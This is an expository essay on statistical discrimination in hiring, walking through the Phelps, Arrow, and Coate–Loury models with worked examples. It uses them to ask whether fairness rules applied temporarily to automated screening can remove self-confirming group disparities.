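# Self-fulfilling group disparities in hiring and what they imply for fairness rules in automated screening

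## How employers judge applicants they know little about

Statistical discrimination means judging an individual partly by beliefs about their group, because information about the individual is incomplete. Hiring is the standard case. An employer sees an applicant's schooling, past jobs and perhaps a test result, often along with signs of sex or ethnic origin, but does not learn how well the applicant does the job until after the hire. Since the early 1970s, economists have worked out what happens when employers fill this gap with beliefs about groups. They have shown that two groups with the same abilities can end up with lastingly different hiring rates. If employers expect less of one group, its members gain less from training and so train less, which confirms the employers' expectations.

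Software now does part of this judging. Little in the economists' models depends on the judge being human, so they also yield predictions about screening software, the fairness rules employers put on it, and whether applying such a rule for only a few years could do lasting good.

### Dislike and inference

Gary Becker developed the older economic theory of discrimination in the 1950s. He assumed that some people will give up money to avoid members of another group, so the theory does not depend on missing information. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, describes this distaste with "discrimination coefficients", which workers and customers can have as well as employers. For example, a worker may refuse a well-paid job under a woman, and a customer may prefer not to deal with a Black car salesman.

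Employers who avoid some workers out of distaste give up profits that other employers can earn by hiring them, as Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains. Becker was not sure that competition would therefore drive out prejudiced employers, because the outcome depends on how tastes vary among employers and on how firms produce. He also thought prejudice among fellow workers and customers was more important and harder for competition to eliminate. Slow job search also helps discrimination persist. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a market in which workers who know that some firms will reject them accept lower offers elsewhere, so even unprejudiced firms offer them less.

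Statistical discrimination does not require dislike of a group. The employer cares only about output and uses group membership as readily available information about it. Competition does not drive out this practice so long as the employer's beliefs are correct. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, argue that employers who wrongly thought one group less able would overpay the other, and doubt that such a mistake could last. The theory therefore has to explain how *correct* beliefs about two groups can differ. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, working independently in the early 1970s, gave different explanations.

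### Phelps: one score, two estimates

In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, Phelps (1972) compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to dine at the hotel. The traveller will miss some good dinners, but the rule is still rational if finding out about restaurants takes a lot of time or money and the hotel restaurant is worse at least half the time.

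Phelps's employer gives each applicant a test, and the result equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error. If skill and error both follow the normal bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimated skill = *w* × test score + (1 − *w*) × group average

where *w* = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of the error)

The weight *w* is the reliability of the test. It ranges from zero, for a worthless test that leaves the employer with only the group average, to one, for a perfect test that makes the group average irrelevant.

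Suppose skill averages 50 points with a variance of 100 in both group A and group B. The error has a variance of 25 for group A and 100 for group B, perhaps because employers understand group B's members less well in an interview. The weight on the score is then 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. If one applicant from each group scores 70, the employer estimates the skill of the applicant from A at 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 and that of the applicant from B at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. If both score 30, the applicant from B gets the higher estimate, 40 compared with 34. A difference in group averages affects the estimates more directly. If the test were equally reliable for both groups, with a weight of 0.8, but skill in group B averaged 40, a score of 70 would lead to an estimate of 66 in A and 64 in B.

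Phelps discussed the noisier test in only a few lines at the end. His main cases were a lower average among Black applicants and a wider spread of ability, which makes their test scores more informative. Aigner and Cain found the assumption of a wider spread unappealing, since the Scholastic Aptitude Test had proved a less reliable guide to college grades for Black students than for white ones. Their deeper objection was that if employers pay workers according to their estimated skill, two groups with the same average skill also receive the same average pay. High scorers in group B earn less than people with the same scores in the other group, but low scorers earn more, and the differences cancel out. There is therefore no discrimination by Aigner and Cain's definition, which compares groups.

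That defence fails once employers use a cut-off. Suppose that in the example they hire only people whose estimated skill is at least 62. An applicant from A then needs a score of 65, and one from B needs 74. About 9 percent of group A and about 4.5 percent of group B qualify, although skill has exactly the same distribution in both. In an earlier draft, *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1974) consider an extreme case, with a perfect test for one group, a worthless test for the other, and a cut-off at average skill. Employers then hire half of the first group and nobody from the second. Aigner and Cain thought this case was closer to college admissions than to most jobs, but it fits any screening process that keeps only the highest-ranked applicants.

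### Arrow: when qualification is a choice

So far we have treated skill as fixed. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a 1983 extension by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to train before they look for work. Because the test is noisy, employers see only part of the resulting gain in skill, so the return on training increases with *w*. With weights of 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, group B would train five eighths as much as group A. The groups would then differ in average skill because the test measures group B's skill less accurately.

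Arrow (1971) did not assume even that difference in *The Theory of Discrimination*, a working paper later published in 1973. In Fang and Moro's account, Arrow's firms have skilled and unskilled jobs, and only trained workers can do the skilled ones. A firm can see an applicant's group but must pay to find out whether the applicant has trained. It also starts with a belief about how common training is in each group.

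In an invented example, a trained worker in a skilled job produces 100, checking whether an applicant has trained costs 20, and unskilled work pays 30. If 80 percent of a group have trained, a firm makes 1.25 checks for each trained worker it finds, at a cost of 25, and competition between firms pushes skilled pay up to the remaining 75. If only 40 percent have trained, the firm makes 2.5 checks at a cost of 50, and skilled pay is 50. Training therefore raises a worker's pay by 45 in the first case and by 20 in the second. The cost of training varies from person to person in the same way in both groups, with 80 percent of people able to train for less than 45 and 40 percent for less than 20. Employers will therefore be right about a group whether they expect 80 percent of it to have trained or 40 percent.

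Each of these beliefs is self-confirming because it leads employers to act in ways that make it true. If employers hold the high belief about group A and the low one about group B, they will observe nothing that contradicts either belief, and no individual in group B with training costs above 20 gains by training. The model does not determine which group ends up behind. Fang and Moro note that most such theories explain why inequality persists and leave its origin to be explained by history.

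Arrow's version has a gap, which Fang and Moro also point out. An untrained worker who takes a skilled job ends up with no pay, so no untrained worker should take one. Coate and Loury's 1993 model gives the argument a stronger basis.

### Steady states and stability

A steady state is a situation that, once reached, repeats every period. If employers expect the same share of trained applicants this year as they found last year, then 40 percent and 80 percent are both steady states in the example. At least one more must lie between them. We set it at 60 percent, where training raises pay by about 37 and exactly 60 percent of people can train for less than that.

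A steady state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The steady states at 40 and 80 percent are stable, but the one at 60 percent is not. If the share of trained workers slips from 60 to 59 percent, firms need more checks, skilled pay falls, and fewer people train the next year, so the share keeps falling until it reaches 40 percent. If the share instead rises to 61 percent, it keeps rising until it reaches 80 percent.

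In the picture, a temporary push has a lasting effect only if it is large enough. If the push raises the share from 40 to 55 percent and then stops, the share drifts back to 40. If it raises the share to 65 percent, the share keeps rising without further pushing. Phelps's setting, by contrast, has only one stable outcome. Test error and group averages don't change, so an employer freed from a rule goes back to the old estimates.

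A small gap between workers can also close or widen depending on whether their job mainly reveals successes or failures. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm can try only one of two workers at a time and starts with the one it thinks very slightly better. Research mostly reveals successes, such as published papers. If none comes, the firm's opinion of the favoured researcher soon falls to the level of the other, and from then on it treats them alike. A night guard's work reveals only failures, so as long as nothing goes wrong, the firm's opinion of the favoured guard rises and it never tries the other.

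It is unclear how much of the inequality in real labour markets these mechanisms explain. Phelps said he did not know whether most discrimination was statistical, but added that statistical discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims". Aigner and Cain concluded that statistical theories probably explain little of the inequality, but they took workers' training as given, which leaves out Arrow's mechanism. *Race Discrimination*, a 2020 review article, reports substantial evidence that discrimination exists but little knowledge of how much of the disparities it explains.

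### Three fairness rules

A requirement to treat groups fairly can mean several things, and these can conflict even in a small example. Twelve people from each of two groups apply for a job. The table sorts them by score and by whether they could do the work.

| Score | Group A, qualified | Group A, unqualified | Group B, qualified | Group B, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
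| 50–59 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–49 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Under 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A **group-blind rule** treats candidates with the same observed record the same way, whatever their group. Phelps mentions the Boston Symphony Orchestra, which auditioned players behind an opaque screen. Deleting the group from a computer's data is a weaker measure than the orchestra's screen because other items in the record often reveal the group, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out. With a cut-off of 60 for everybody, the employer hires 7 of the 12 applicants from group A and 3 of the 12 from group B. Those hired include 6 of the 8 qualified applicants in A but only 2 of the 4 in B.

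**Equal selection rates**, also called demographic or statistical parity, require the employer to select the same share of each group's applicants. If the employer keeps the cut-off at 60 for group A and lowers it to 40 for group B, it selects 7 of 12 applicants from each. The four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is looser, since a group's selection rate only has to reach 80 percent of the highest group's. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes parity as a stricter form of that rule. In US employment practice, a rate significantly below the highest group's, usually less than four fifths of it, counts as adverse impact. With the single cut-off, group B's rate was 43 percent of group A's.

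Hardt and colleagues proposed **equal error rates**, or equalized odds. This criterion requires the employer to accept qualified candidates at the same rate in each group, and to accept unqualified candidates at the same rate in each group. A cut-off of 50 for group B meets this requirement, because the employer then accepts three quarters of the qualified candidates and one quarter of the unqualified candidates in both groups. The selection rates are 7 of 12 and 5 of 12, so their ratio is 5/7, which is still below four fifths.

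No single cut-off in the table satisfies either of the other two rules unless the employer accepts everyone or no one. Equal selection rates and equal error rates also conflict beyond this table. A group's selection rate is the share of qualified applicants times their acceptance rate, plus the share of unqualified applicants times theirs. If two groups have the same acceptance rates for qualified and for unqualified applicants, but different shares of qualified applicants, their selection rates can match only if the employer accepts qualified and unqualified applicants equally often, which makes the score useless.

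Hardt and colleagues object that when groups differ in how many applicants are qualified, requiring equal selection rates prevents an employer from selecting exactly the qualified applicants. An employer could also meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. But the first objection takes the difference in qualification as given. In Arrow's market, that difference results from how employers hire, so a rule that makes selection somewhat less accurate this year might change who is qualified in a few years.

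### From application to recorded outcome

Hiring software works in stages. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) distinguishes four, starting with sourcing, the search for candidates. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) lists the later stages as screening, selection and evaluation after hiring. In a typical screening system, a developer trains a model on records of past applicants or employees. The model gives each new applicant a score, the employer sets a cut-off, and a recruiter reviews those who meet it. The firm later records how its hires turned out, and those records become training data for the next version.

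The score corresponds to Phelps's estimate, and the cut-off is the standard applicants must meet. The accumulated records replace an employer's beliefs about a group. Because these records cover only people the firm hired, past hiring can also affect how noisy the score is for each group.

A fairness rule that moves the cut-off changes who gets hired, then what is in the records and, if applicants respond, who chooses to train. Fang and Moro allow that a temporary quota might end inequality by bringing both groups to the same outcome, but in the models they survey, unequal outcomes typically remain possible even while employers meet the quota. So it is far from clear that a rule would have any lasting effect once employers drop it.

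## The basic model of self-confirming beliefs and equal selection rates

Arrow's model shows how a low opinion of a group can confirm itself, but it doesn't address government intervention. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury asked whether a minority's gains under affirmative action would survive the end of the policy. They define affirmative action as a rule requiring equal selection rates for the better jobs.

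In Arrow's model, firms pay the two groups different wages for the same job. Coate and Loury instead assume that everyone in a job earns the same, including an untrained worker who gets it by luck, and that the groups differ only in their chance of getting the better job. This gives untrained workers a reason to apply, which was missing from Arrow's argument. Equal pay within a job is also more realistic, since unequal pay for the same work openly breaks equal-employment law and is fairly easy to detect.

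### Beliefs, standards and training

Many identical employers each meet many workers at random. The workers belong to two groups, B and W. Everyone can do the ordinary job, but only qualified workers can do the better one. Events run in this order:

1. Each worker decides whether to invest, for example by studying hard at school or learning good work habits. The cost varies from person to person, and G(c) is the share of people whose cost is at most c. This share is the same in both groups.
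2. The employer sees the worker's group and a signal θ between 0 and 1, such as a test or interview result, but not the investment itself. Qualified workers tend to have higher signals. The test is equally accurate for both groups, so Phelps's noisier test plays no part.
3. The employer fills the better job. A qualified worker in it brings a gain and an unqualified one a loss. The worker receives a reward w either way (w no longer stands for Phelps's weight).

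Suppose the employer believes that a share π of a group is qualified. Write fq(θ) and fu(θ) for how common a signal is among qualified and unqualified workers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a worker with signal θ is qualified are π/(1 − π) multiplied by fq(θ)/fu(θ). Those odds rise with the signal, so the employer's best policy is a single cut-off, the standard:

s*(π) = the lowest θ at which [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [fq(θ) ÷ fu(θ)] ≥ loss ÷ gain

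The better the employer's opinion of the group, the lower the standard. Now take the worker's side. Let Fq(s) and Fu(s) be the chances that a qualified and an unqualified worker fall below the standard s. Training raises the chance of getting the job by the difference between them, so it is worth

β(s) = w[Fu(s) − Fq(s)]

Everyone whose cost is below β(s) trains, which makes the qualified share G(β(s)). A self-confirming belief is therefore one that solves

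π = G(β(s*(π)))

This equation can have several solutions because training has little benefit when the standard is very low or very high. At a standard of 0 everyone is hired, trained or not, and at a standard of 1 nobody is. The benefit rises to a single peak in between, where the standard is set at the signal that is equally common among qualified and unqualified workers. Above that peak, a lower standard leads more workers to train, which in turn justifies a lower standard. A group can therefore settle at a high standard with few qualified members or at a lower standard with many.

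Coate and Loury assume that signal distributions are smooth and that no one can train at zero cost. They prove that at least two steady states with some training exist if, at some standard, more people would train than the employer must expect to be qualified in order to choose that standard. This condition holds if the reward is large enough, or if the gain is large enough relative to the loss. There is also a steady state with no training, in which employers expect nobody in the group to be qualified, refuse everyone, and so give nobody a reason to train.

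We can find which of these states are stable by putting this year's share into the right-hand side of the equation to get next year's. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) restates the model for an employer who deploys a hiring policy and workers who respond to it. In its version, the workforce turns over slowly as new workers enter and old ones retire. Coate and Loury expect lasting discrimination to involve stable beliefs, since small misjudgements would upset unstable ones.

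### A test with three results

Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test whose result can be pass, fail or unclear. The numbers here are invented to fit their illustration. Training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward is 1, so the share of people who train equals the benefit of training. Qualified workers' signals are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, and unqualified workers' from 0 to 0.8. A signal above 0.8 proves that a worker is qualified, and one below 0.6 proves that the worker is unqualified. Half of the qualified workers and a quarter of the unqualified ones have signals between these two values. The employer gains 4.5 from a good assignment and loses 10 from a bad one.

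The employer's only real decision is whether to accept unclear results. Accepting them is worthwhile if π × 0.5 × 4.5 is at least (1 − π) × 0.25 × 10, which means that at least 52.6 percent of the group must be qualified. The employer sets the standard at 0.6 if the qualified share is above that level and at 0.8 if it is below. The table gives workers' full response to these and some other standards.

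| Standard | Chance of selection if qualified | Chance of selection if unqualified | Share who train | Share of group selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% | 25% | 81.25% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 25% | 75% | 81.25% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If employers believe that the share of group W that trains is above the dividing line, they set the group's standard at 0.6, and 75 percent train. If they believe that the share of group B is below the line, they set its standard at 0.8, and 50 percent train. Both beliefs prove correct, because the line lies between 50 and 75 percent. Both outcomes are also stable, because a small change in the share that trains would not move either group across the line. Employers select 81.25 percent of W and 25 percent of B, although the groups have the same abilities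 and costs.

Group B's state is worse for both workers and employers. Trained workers get the job half the time in B and always in W, while untrained workers never get it in B and get it a quarter of the time in W. Employers earn about 1.1 per worker from B and 2.75 from W. Onuchic points out that the groups do not interact in the model, so W would lose nothing if B moved to the better state.

An employer would lose by trying to correct the disparity alone. If it lowered its standard for B workers to 0.6, it would accept those with unclear results, a third of whom are unqualified, and lose an average of a third of a point on each. Its applicants would not improve, because workers do not know which employer they will meet and so train for the standard they expect across the market. This holds even if every employer understands the mechanism. Coate and Loury see an exception for a firm whose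 workers invest after joining, by learning how the firm operates. Such a firm could try different promotion standards and learn that its low opinion of B workers was causing the problem.

### Imposing equal selection rates

The simplest remedy would be a group-blind rule, which would give both groups the same reason to train. Coate and Loury set it aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer saw. Selection rates are much easier for an outsider to check than whether two tenure decisions applied the same standard, which is the example they give.

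Suppose the regulator requires equal selection rates and W makes up 90 percent of workers. The employer can comply by refusing W workers with unclear results or by accepting B workers who failed. Each refused W worker costs 2.43 in expected profit, since six in seven of them are qualified, while each accepted B worker who failed costs 10. But W is nine times as large as B, so it takes nine refusals in W to close the gap as much as one extra acceptance in B. Nine refusals cost about 22, so the employer keeps its standard for W and lowers its standard for B.

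Assume that employers know what share of each year's workers is qualified, and that workers decide whether to train based on the previous year's standard. In the first year, 50 percent of B workers are qualified. To select 81.25 percent of the group, employers have to accept everyone with an unclear result and half of those who fail, which means a standard of 0.3. An untrained B worker then has a 62.5 percent chance of being selected. Training raises that chance by only 37.5 percentage points, so 37.5 percent of the next year's workers train. With fewer qualified workers in the group, employers must accept more of those who fail to reach the same selection rate, and the standard falls to 0.24. The qualified share then falls to 30 percent, then 26.8 percent, and settles at 25 percent, with a standard of 0.2.

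Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The regulator sees full compliance, with 81.25 percent of each group in the better job. But the employer sees that 92 percent of the selected W workers can do that job, compared with only 31 percent of the selected B workers, down from 100 percent before the rule.

A second outcome also satisfies the rule. If 75 percent of B were qualified, employers would choose a standard of 0.6 for both groups even without the rule. With so few B workers, however, the rule makes this state unstable. If B's share slips to 74 percent, employers have to accept a few B workers who fail to keep the rates equal. The share then drops to 72 percent, then 67, and eventually 25. Coate and Loury prove that in a market like this one, where B is rare enough and more than half of W train, the patronizing outcome is the stable one.

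The effect of ending the rule depends on the state the market has reached. If 75 percent of each group trains, employers don't change their behavior and the gain is permanent. If only 25 percent of B trains, employers immediately return to a standard of 0.8 and select only 12.5 percent of B that year. The higher standard raises training in B back to 50 percent, and the market returns to its starting point, with 25 percent of B in the better job. Keeping the rule longer would not have helped, because the share of B that trains stays below the dividing line while the rule is in force.

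The rule can even reverse a recovery. Suppose a training programme has raised B's share to 60 percent. Without the rule, employers would lower B's standard to 0.6, and the share would rise to 75 percent the next year. Under the rule, they must also accept some B workers who failed, and the share falls to 47 percent.

### When a temporary rule must succeed

Much of this depends on the size of group B. If the two groups are the same size, the employer loses 2.43 by refusing an unclear W worker and still loses 10 by accepting a failing B worker, so it refuses unclear W workers. It accepts B's unclear results, which puts B's standard at 0.6, and turns away about 43 percent of W's unclear results. The next year 75 percent of B and 64 percent of W are qualified. Both figures are above the dividing line, so the regulator could drop the rule after one year and both groups would settle at 75 percent.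 With these numbers, one year of the rule is enough if B makes up more than about a fifth of workers, but no length of time is enough if B's share is smaller.

Coate and Loury also give a condition that does not depend on group size. Consider the share of a group that employers select once workers have fully responded to a standard s:

share selected = [1 − Fu(s)] + G(β(s)) × [Fu(s) − Fq(s)]

A higher standard lowers the share selected by excluding some workers, but below the peak it also raises the share by leading more people to train, since trained workers pass more often. In the table, the second effect is larger when the standard rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the share selected increases from 75 to 81.25 percent. As a result, standards of 0.2 and 0.6 produce the same selection rate, and employers can satisfy the rule with either.

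Proposition 2 in their paper covers the case in which the share selected always falls as the standard rises, so each selection rate corresponds to only one standard. In any steady state under the rule, equal selection rates therefore mean that both groups face the same standard and train equally, and that employers have the same opinion of both. Once the market reaches such a state, the rule no longer constrains anyone, and the regulator can lift it without consequence.

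The condition is hard to check directly, so Coate and Loury offer a rule of thumb. A parity rule will remove the stereotype if the test is a weak indicator of who has trained, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the standard that rewards it most. For evenly spread costs, the first criterion is that the lowest possible signal is less than twice as common among unqualified workers as among qualified ones. If costs follow an exponential distribution, the limit is about 8.4 times. The second criterion is that the greatest possible benefit is below the average cost. The example meets neither criterion, because a low signal proves that a worker is unqualified and the greatest benefit, 0.75, exceeds the average cost of 0.5.

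Different numbers illustrate the proposition. Suppose the reward is 0.6, the gain from a good assignment is 8, and everything else stays the same, including W's 90 percent share. Before the rule, 45 percent of W and 30 percent of B train, and the dividing line is 38.5 percent. Employers again respond to the rule by accepting some failing B workers, but the lower standard still gives B more reason to train than the old one did. The share of B that trains rises from 30 percent to 35.4, 38.3 and 40.1 percent over three years, and would eventually reach 45 percent. If the rule ends after two years, employers find that 38.3 percent of new B workers are qualified, just under the dividing line, and the share falls back to 30 percent. If it ends after three years, they find that 40.1 percent are qualified, which is above the line, and the share rises to 45 percent without the rule.

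The length of a temporary rule therefore determines the outcome in some markets and makes no difference in others. The rule of thumb favours markets with poor tests. A very accurate test can make a patronizing outcome worse, because untrained workers then depend heavily on the employer's willingness to overlook a failure. Replacing casual interviews with a more accurate screening tool does not necessarily make a parity rule safer.

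Coate and Loury prove that patronizing equilibria occur with smooth signals as well as with the artificial three-result test. This holds over a range of rewards and payoffs, whenever the share selected rises with the standard somewhere below the peak and B is a small enough part of the workforce. They add that such an equilibrium may raise B's qualified share enough for the market to reach the better state after the rule is removed, though in the main example it lowers that share.

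### Equality at the lower level

Under Proposition 2, employers end up with the same opinion of both groups, but that opinion may be low. In a footnote, Coate and Loury warn that employers might come to think less of W instead of more of B, which could leave both groups worse off.

This can happen in the example if a good assignment is worth only 2. Employers then accept unclear results only from a group in which at least 71.4 percent are qualified. At 75 percent, W is barely above that threshold, so its workers with unclear results bring in very little profit. Suppose W makes up 60 percent of workers and the regulator imposes equal rates. Employers lose the least profit by refusing every W worker with an unclear result and accepting a third of the B workers with unclear results. The next year, only 50 percent of W and 58 percent of B have trained. If the rule then ends, both shares are below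 the threshold, so employers hold both groups to a standard of 0.8 and both settle at 50 percent. A single year of the rule has removed the disparity by permanently lowering the share of W workers who are qualified.

Equal selection rates also raise a problem when the disadvantage is real rather than self-confirming. Suppose B has higher training costs because of worse schools, and a rule narrows the gap in selection rates without closing it. Employers lower B's standard slightly and raise W's. If both standards were below the peak, the level at which workers have the most reason to train, B has less reason to train and W has more, so the skill gap widens even as more B workers hold good jobs. If both were above the peak, the skill gap narrows along with the gap in selection rates.

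### Paying workers instead of pressing employers

The patronizing outcome arises because the rule affects workers only through employers, who can comply by lowering the standard for B workers. Coate and Loury therefore propose rewarding B workers directly for getting the better job. This bonus makes training more attractive at any given standard. Employers may still lower the standard afterwards, but they do so because more B workers are qualified.

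In the main example, a 10 percent bonus raises the benefit of training at a standard of 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.55. The share of B who train rises to 55 percent, above the dividing line of 52.6 percent, so employers lower the standard to 0.6. If the bonus continues, 82.5 percent of B train, more than in W. When the bonus ends, the share settles at 75 percent. A 3 percent bonus would have no lasting effect. It would raise the share to only 51.5 percent, so employers would keep the high standard, and the share would return to 50 percent when the bonus ended.

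Paying *employers* for each B worker in the better job is less reliable. With the three-result test, a moderate payment works because employers lower B's standard to 0.6 and stop there, where the incentive to train is strongest. With smooth signals, they may lower it further. Coate and Loury show that if W's standard is already below the point where the incentive peaks, no payment to employers can remove the stereotype, and a large one can leave employers with an even lower opinion of B. This would also happen in the example with a payment of more than 10, because employers would accept every B worker and none of them would train.

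Paying for the training itself would easily end the bad state, but Coate and Loury assume that regulators, like employers, cannot observe the relevant effort, such as how hard someone studied. Their proposed bonus for getting the job also fails if employers accept nobody from B, because none of its members would receive it. In that case, they think a parity rule may be the only way to make progress.

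### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Who gains from the rule depends heavily on the model's assumption that the reward for the better job is fixed. B workers in the patronizing equilibrium are better off than before the rule for as long as it lasts, since they get the better job far more often at the same pay. Fang and Moro regard the fixed wage as a weakness. They describe later work by Moro and Norman in which firms compete for workers and wages adjust. In that model, the rule directly increases the incentive to train for the group it is meant to help, but it can also lower their pay, and unequal outcomes can persist. A quota works in that simplified market if the regulator also requires equal average pay for both groups within each job, but Fang and Moro doubt that such a policy would be easy to carry out in a more complicated one. Coate and Loury did not think that fixed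 wages drove their results about employers' beliefs.

Other changes to the model lead to different policy conclusions. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022), a promotion quota removes the discriminatory equilibrium without creating a patronizing one. In *Complementary Bias*, Craig and Fryer (2017) also model workers' beliefs about whether a firm has made the investments they need to thrive there. Pessimism on either side can then keep a group behind, and affirmative action is much less effective than in the traditional models. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) finds that a temporary rule is the best policy when the problem is a shortage of data about a minority rather than the minority's incentives.

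In a companion paper, *Antidiscrimination Enforcement and the Problem of Patronization* (1993), Coate and Loury add employers who are also prejudiced against the minority. In that case, according to Fang and Moro, targets that rise gradually may be more likely to end the disparity than a demand for immediate proportional representation. With a small first step, employers lower the standard less, and workers have time to respond before the next step. Theory alone does not settle which outcome a real market would reach. *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) examines the question in a laboratory experiment.

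## Group reputation, unequal access to resources and the case for a temporary rule

Coate and Loury's model leaves out two ways in which a group's past affects its new workers. It assumes that each new set of workers has the same training costs as the last, and that employers know how many of them have trained. In practice, an employer who can't tell newcomers from older members of their group judges them partly by what the older members did. The older members' success also affects the schooling, advice and contacts that young people can get. Both effects make it harder for a group to recover from a bad start, but the second is also the basis of an argument that a temporary rule can succeed if it applies at the beginning of working life.

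### Why optimism may not be enough

If only beliefs keep a group in a bad state, a change of expectations might seem able to end it overnight. Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, show that this is often impossible. They take the test with three results, pass, fail and unclear, and add a workforce that turns over slowly. Newcomers decide once, at the start of their careers, whether to train. Employers accept a group's unclear results only if the trained share of all its working members has reached the dividing line. A newcomer who trains today therefore earns a smaller return until the group reaches the line, T years from now, and a larger one after that:

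value of training = [ω ÷ (δ + λ)] × [1 − pq + (pq − pu) × e^(−(δ + λ)T)]

Here ω is the yearly reward for holding the better job, λ is the rate at which workers retire, and δ is the rate at which they discount the future. The chance of an unclear result is pq for a qualified worker and pu for an unqualified one.

This example uses the test from the previous section, where pq is 0.5, pu is 0.25 and the dividing line is 52.6 percent. Suppose that λ and δ are both 2.5 percent a year and that holding the better job for a whole career is worth 1. In group B, 30 percent of people always train, 20 percent never do, and the other half train if training is worth at least 0.6 to them. Training is worth 0.5 if employers never accept B's unclear results and 0.75 if they always do. The share of B that trains can therefore stay at either 30 percent or 80 percent indefinitely.

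Suppose that all of B's newcomers become optimistic. Even if 80 percent of them train from today on, the group needs 24 years to get from 30 percent to the dividing line, because older workers leave only gradually. But a newcomer with a training cost of 0.6 gains from training only if employers change their behavior within 18 years. The first newcomers therefore don't train, because they correctly expect the better treatment to come too late for them, and the recovery never begins.

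From a starting point of 40 percent, the same climb takes 15 years, so training pays if others train too. The boundary between the two cases is

π̄ = h − (h − π*) × [ω(pq − pu) ÷ ((δ + λ)c − ω(1 − pq))]^(λ ÷ (δ + λ))

where h is the share who train when it is worthwhile (80 percent), π* is the dividing line and c is the cost of 0.6. This gives about 37 percent. Kim and Loury call the range below it the reputation trap, because no expectations can rescue a group that starts there. Between 37 and 52.6 percent, expectations decide the outcome. If newcomers believe that employers will come round, enough of them train to make it happen, and if they believe the opposite, the group sinks back to 30 percent. The more heavily workers discount the future, the larger the trap.

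A temporary programme that raises B's share from 30 to 40 percent can therefore be enough if newcomers expect the recovery to continue after it ends. If they don't, the programme has to raise the share to 52.6 percent.

Not every low state is a trap. When training costs are spread evenly, a group in the low state πL can't recover by optimism alone if

π* ≥ πL + (πH − πL) ÷ (δ/λ + 2)

where πH is the high state. In the previous section's main example the two states were 50 and 75 percent. With equal rates of retirement and discounting, the right-hand side is 58.3 percent, which is above the dividing line of 52.6, so optimism could rescue group B. In the variant where a good assignment was worth only 2 to employers, the line was at 71.4 percent. B would be trapped there even if its members cared about the distant future as much as about today.

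Kim and Loury then calculate how large a training subsidy must be to make recovery possible. In the variant, where training costs range from 0 to 1, the subsidy must be about 0.13. A subsidy of 0.10 would raise the trained share from 50 to 60 percent and hold it there, so the government could pay for decades without changing employers' behavior. With a subsidy between 0.13 and 0.21, the group can recover only if newcomers expect it to, while a subsidy above 0.21 is enough on its own.

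More favourable hiring standards also work only if they go far enough. Employers would have to accept at least 79 percent of B's unclear results for the group to reach the line. This policy doesn't help people who fail the test, so it strengthens the incentive to train. Employers might even help without a rule, since Kim and Loury (2009), in *Group Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, find that helping a trapped group recover can be profitable for employers if they coordinate well.

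Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, is less hopeful that optimistic expectations can change a group's outcome. The value of one person's record depends on the record of the group. A doctor who is sued for malpractice loses many patients if people think that only careless doctors are sued, but few if suits seem common and uninformative. Levin adds random changes in the cost of effort, and assumes that conditions could become so good that everyone able to make an effort would do so, or so bad that nobody would. These assumptions leave only one equilibrium, so optimism alone can't determine whether newcomers invest. They invest if current conditions are good enough, and the worse their group's reputation, the better conditions have to be.

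In the version of the model about discrimination, a group gets better access to resources, which lowers its training costs. The new costs would be low enough to sustain a high level of training if the group already had one. But employers still meet many older workers who didn't train, so a newcomer's return on training stays low and investment doesn't increase. Recovery requires a much larger improvement in access. So Levin disagrees with Kim and Loury about the power of expectations, but they agree that a small improvement can fail where a large one would succeed.

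Both results depend on employers being unable to tell generations of workers apart. If employers could see when each applicant trained, they could judge newcomers by their own cohort, and older workers' records would no longer hold newcomers back. Dates of birth and graduation give employers some of this information, so the trap is probably weaker for school leavers than for mid-career applicants.

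### When a poor record raises the cost of training

Newcomers may inherit a disadvantage even if employers judge them separately. In *Group Inequality* (2014), Bowles, Loury and Sethi model how neighbourhood segregation affects access to the resources people need to acquire skills. A person's training costs depend on the share of skilled people among those whose knowledge and contacts they can draw on, and segregation affects who those people are. If the two groups mixed completely, their members would draw on the same pool, and a difference in skills among the parents would not by itself give the children different training costs.

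Group disparities can also persist through family income. Kim and Loury describe a 2006 model by Antonovics in which discrimination lowers parents' wages, so they have less to spend on their children's education. Employers' lower expectations of the children are then accurate. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021) also links generations, with opportunities that raise the standing of both recipients and their descendants. A planner who takes the descendants into account may favour disadvantaged candidates to increase total benefit, even without a separate goal of equality. But the people in that model don't respond strategically, so it can't show whether a preference would weaken their incentive to prepare.

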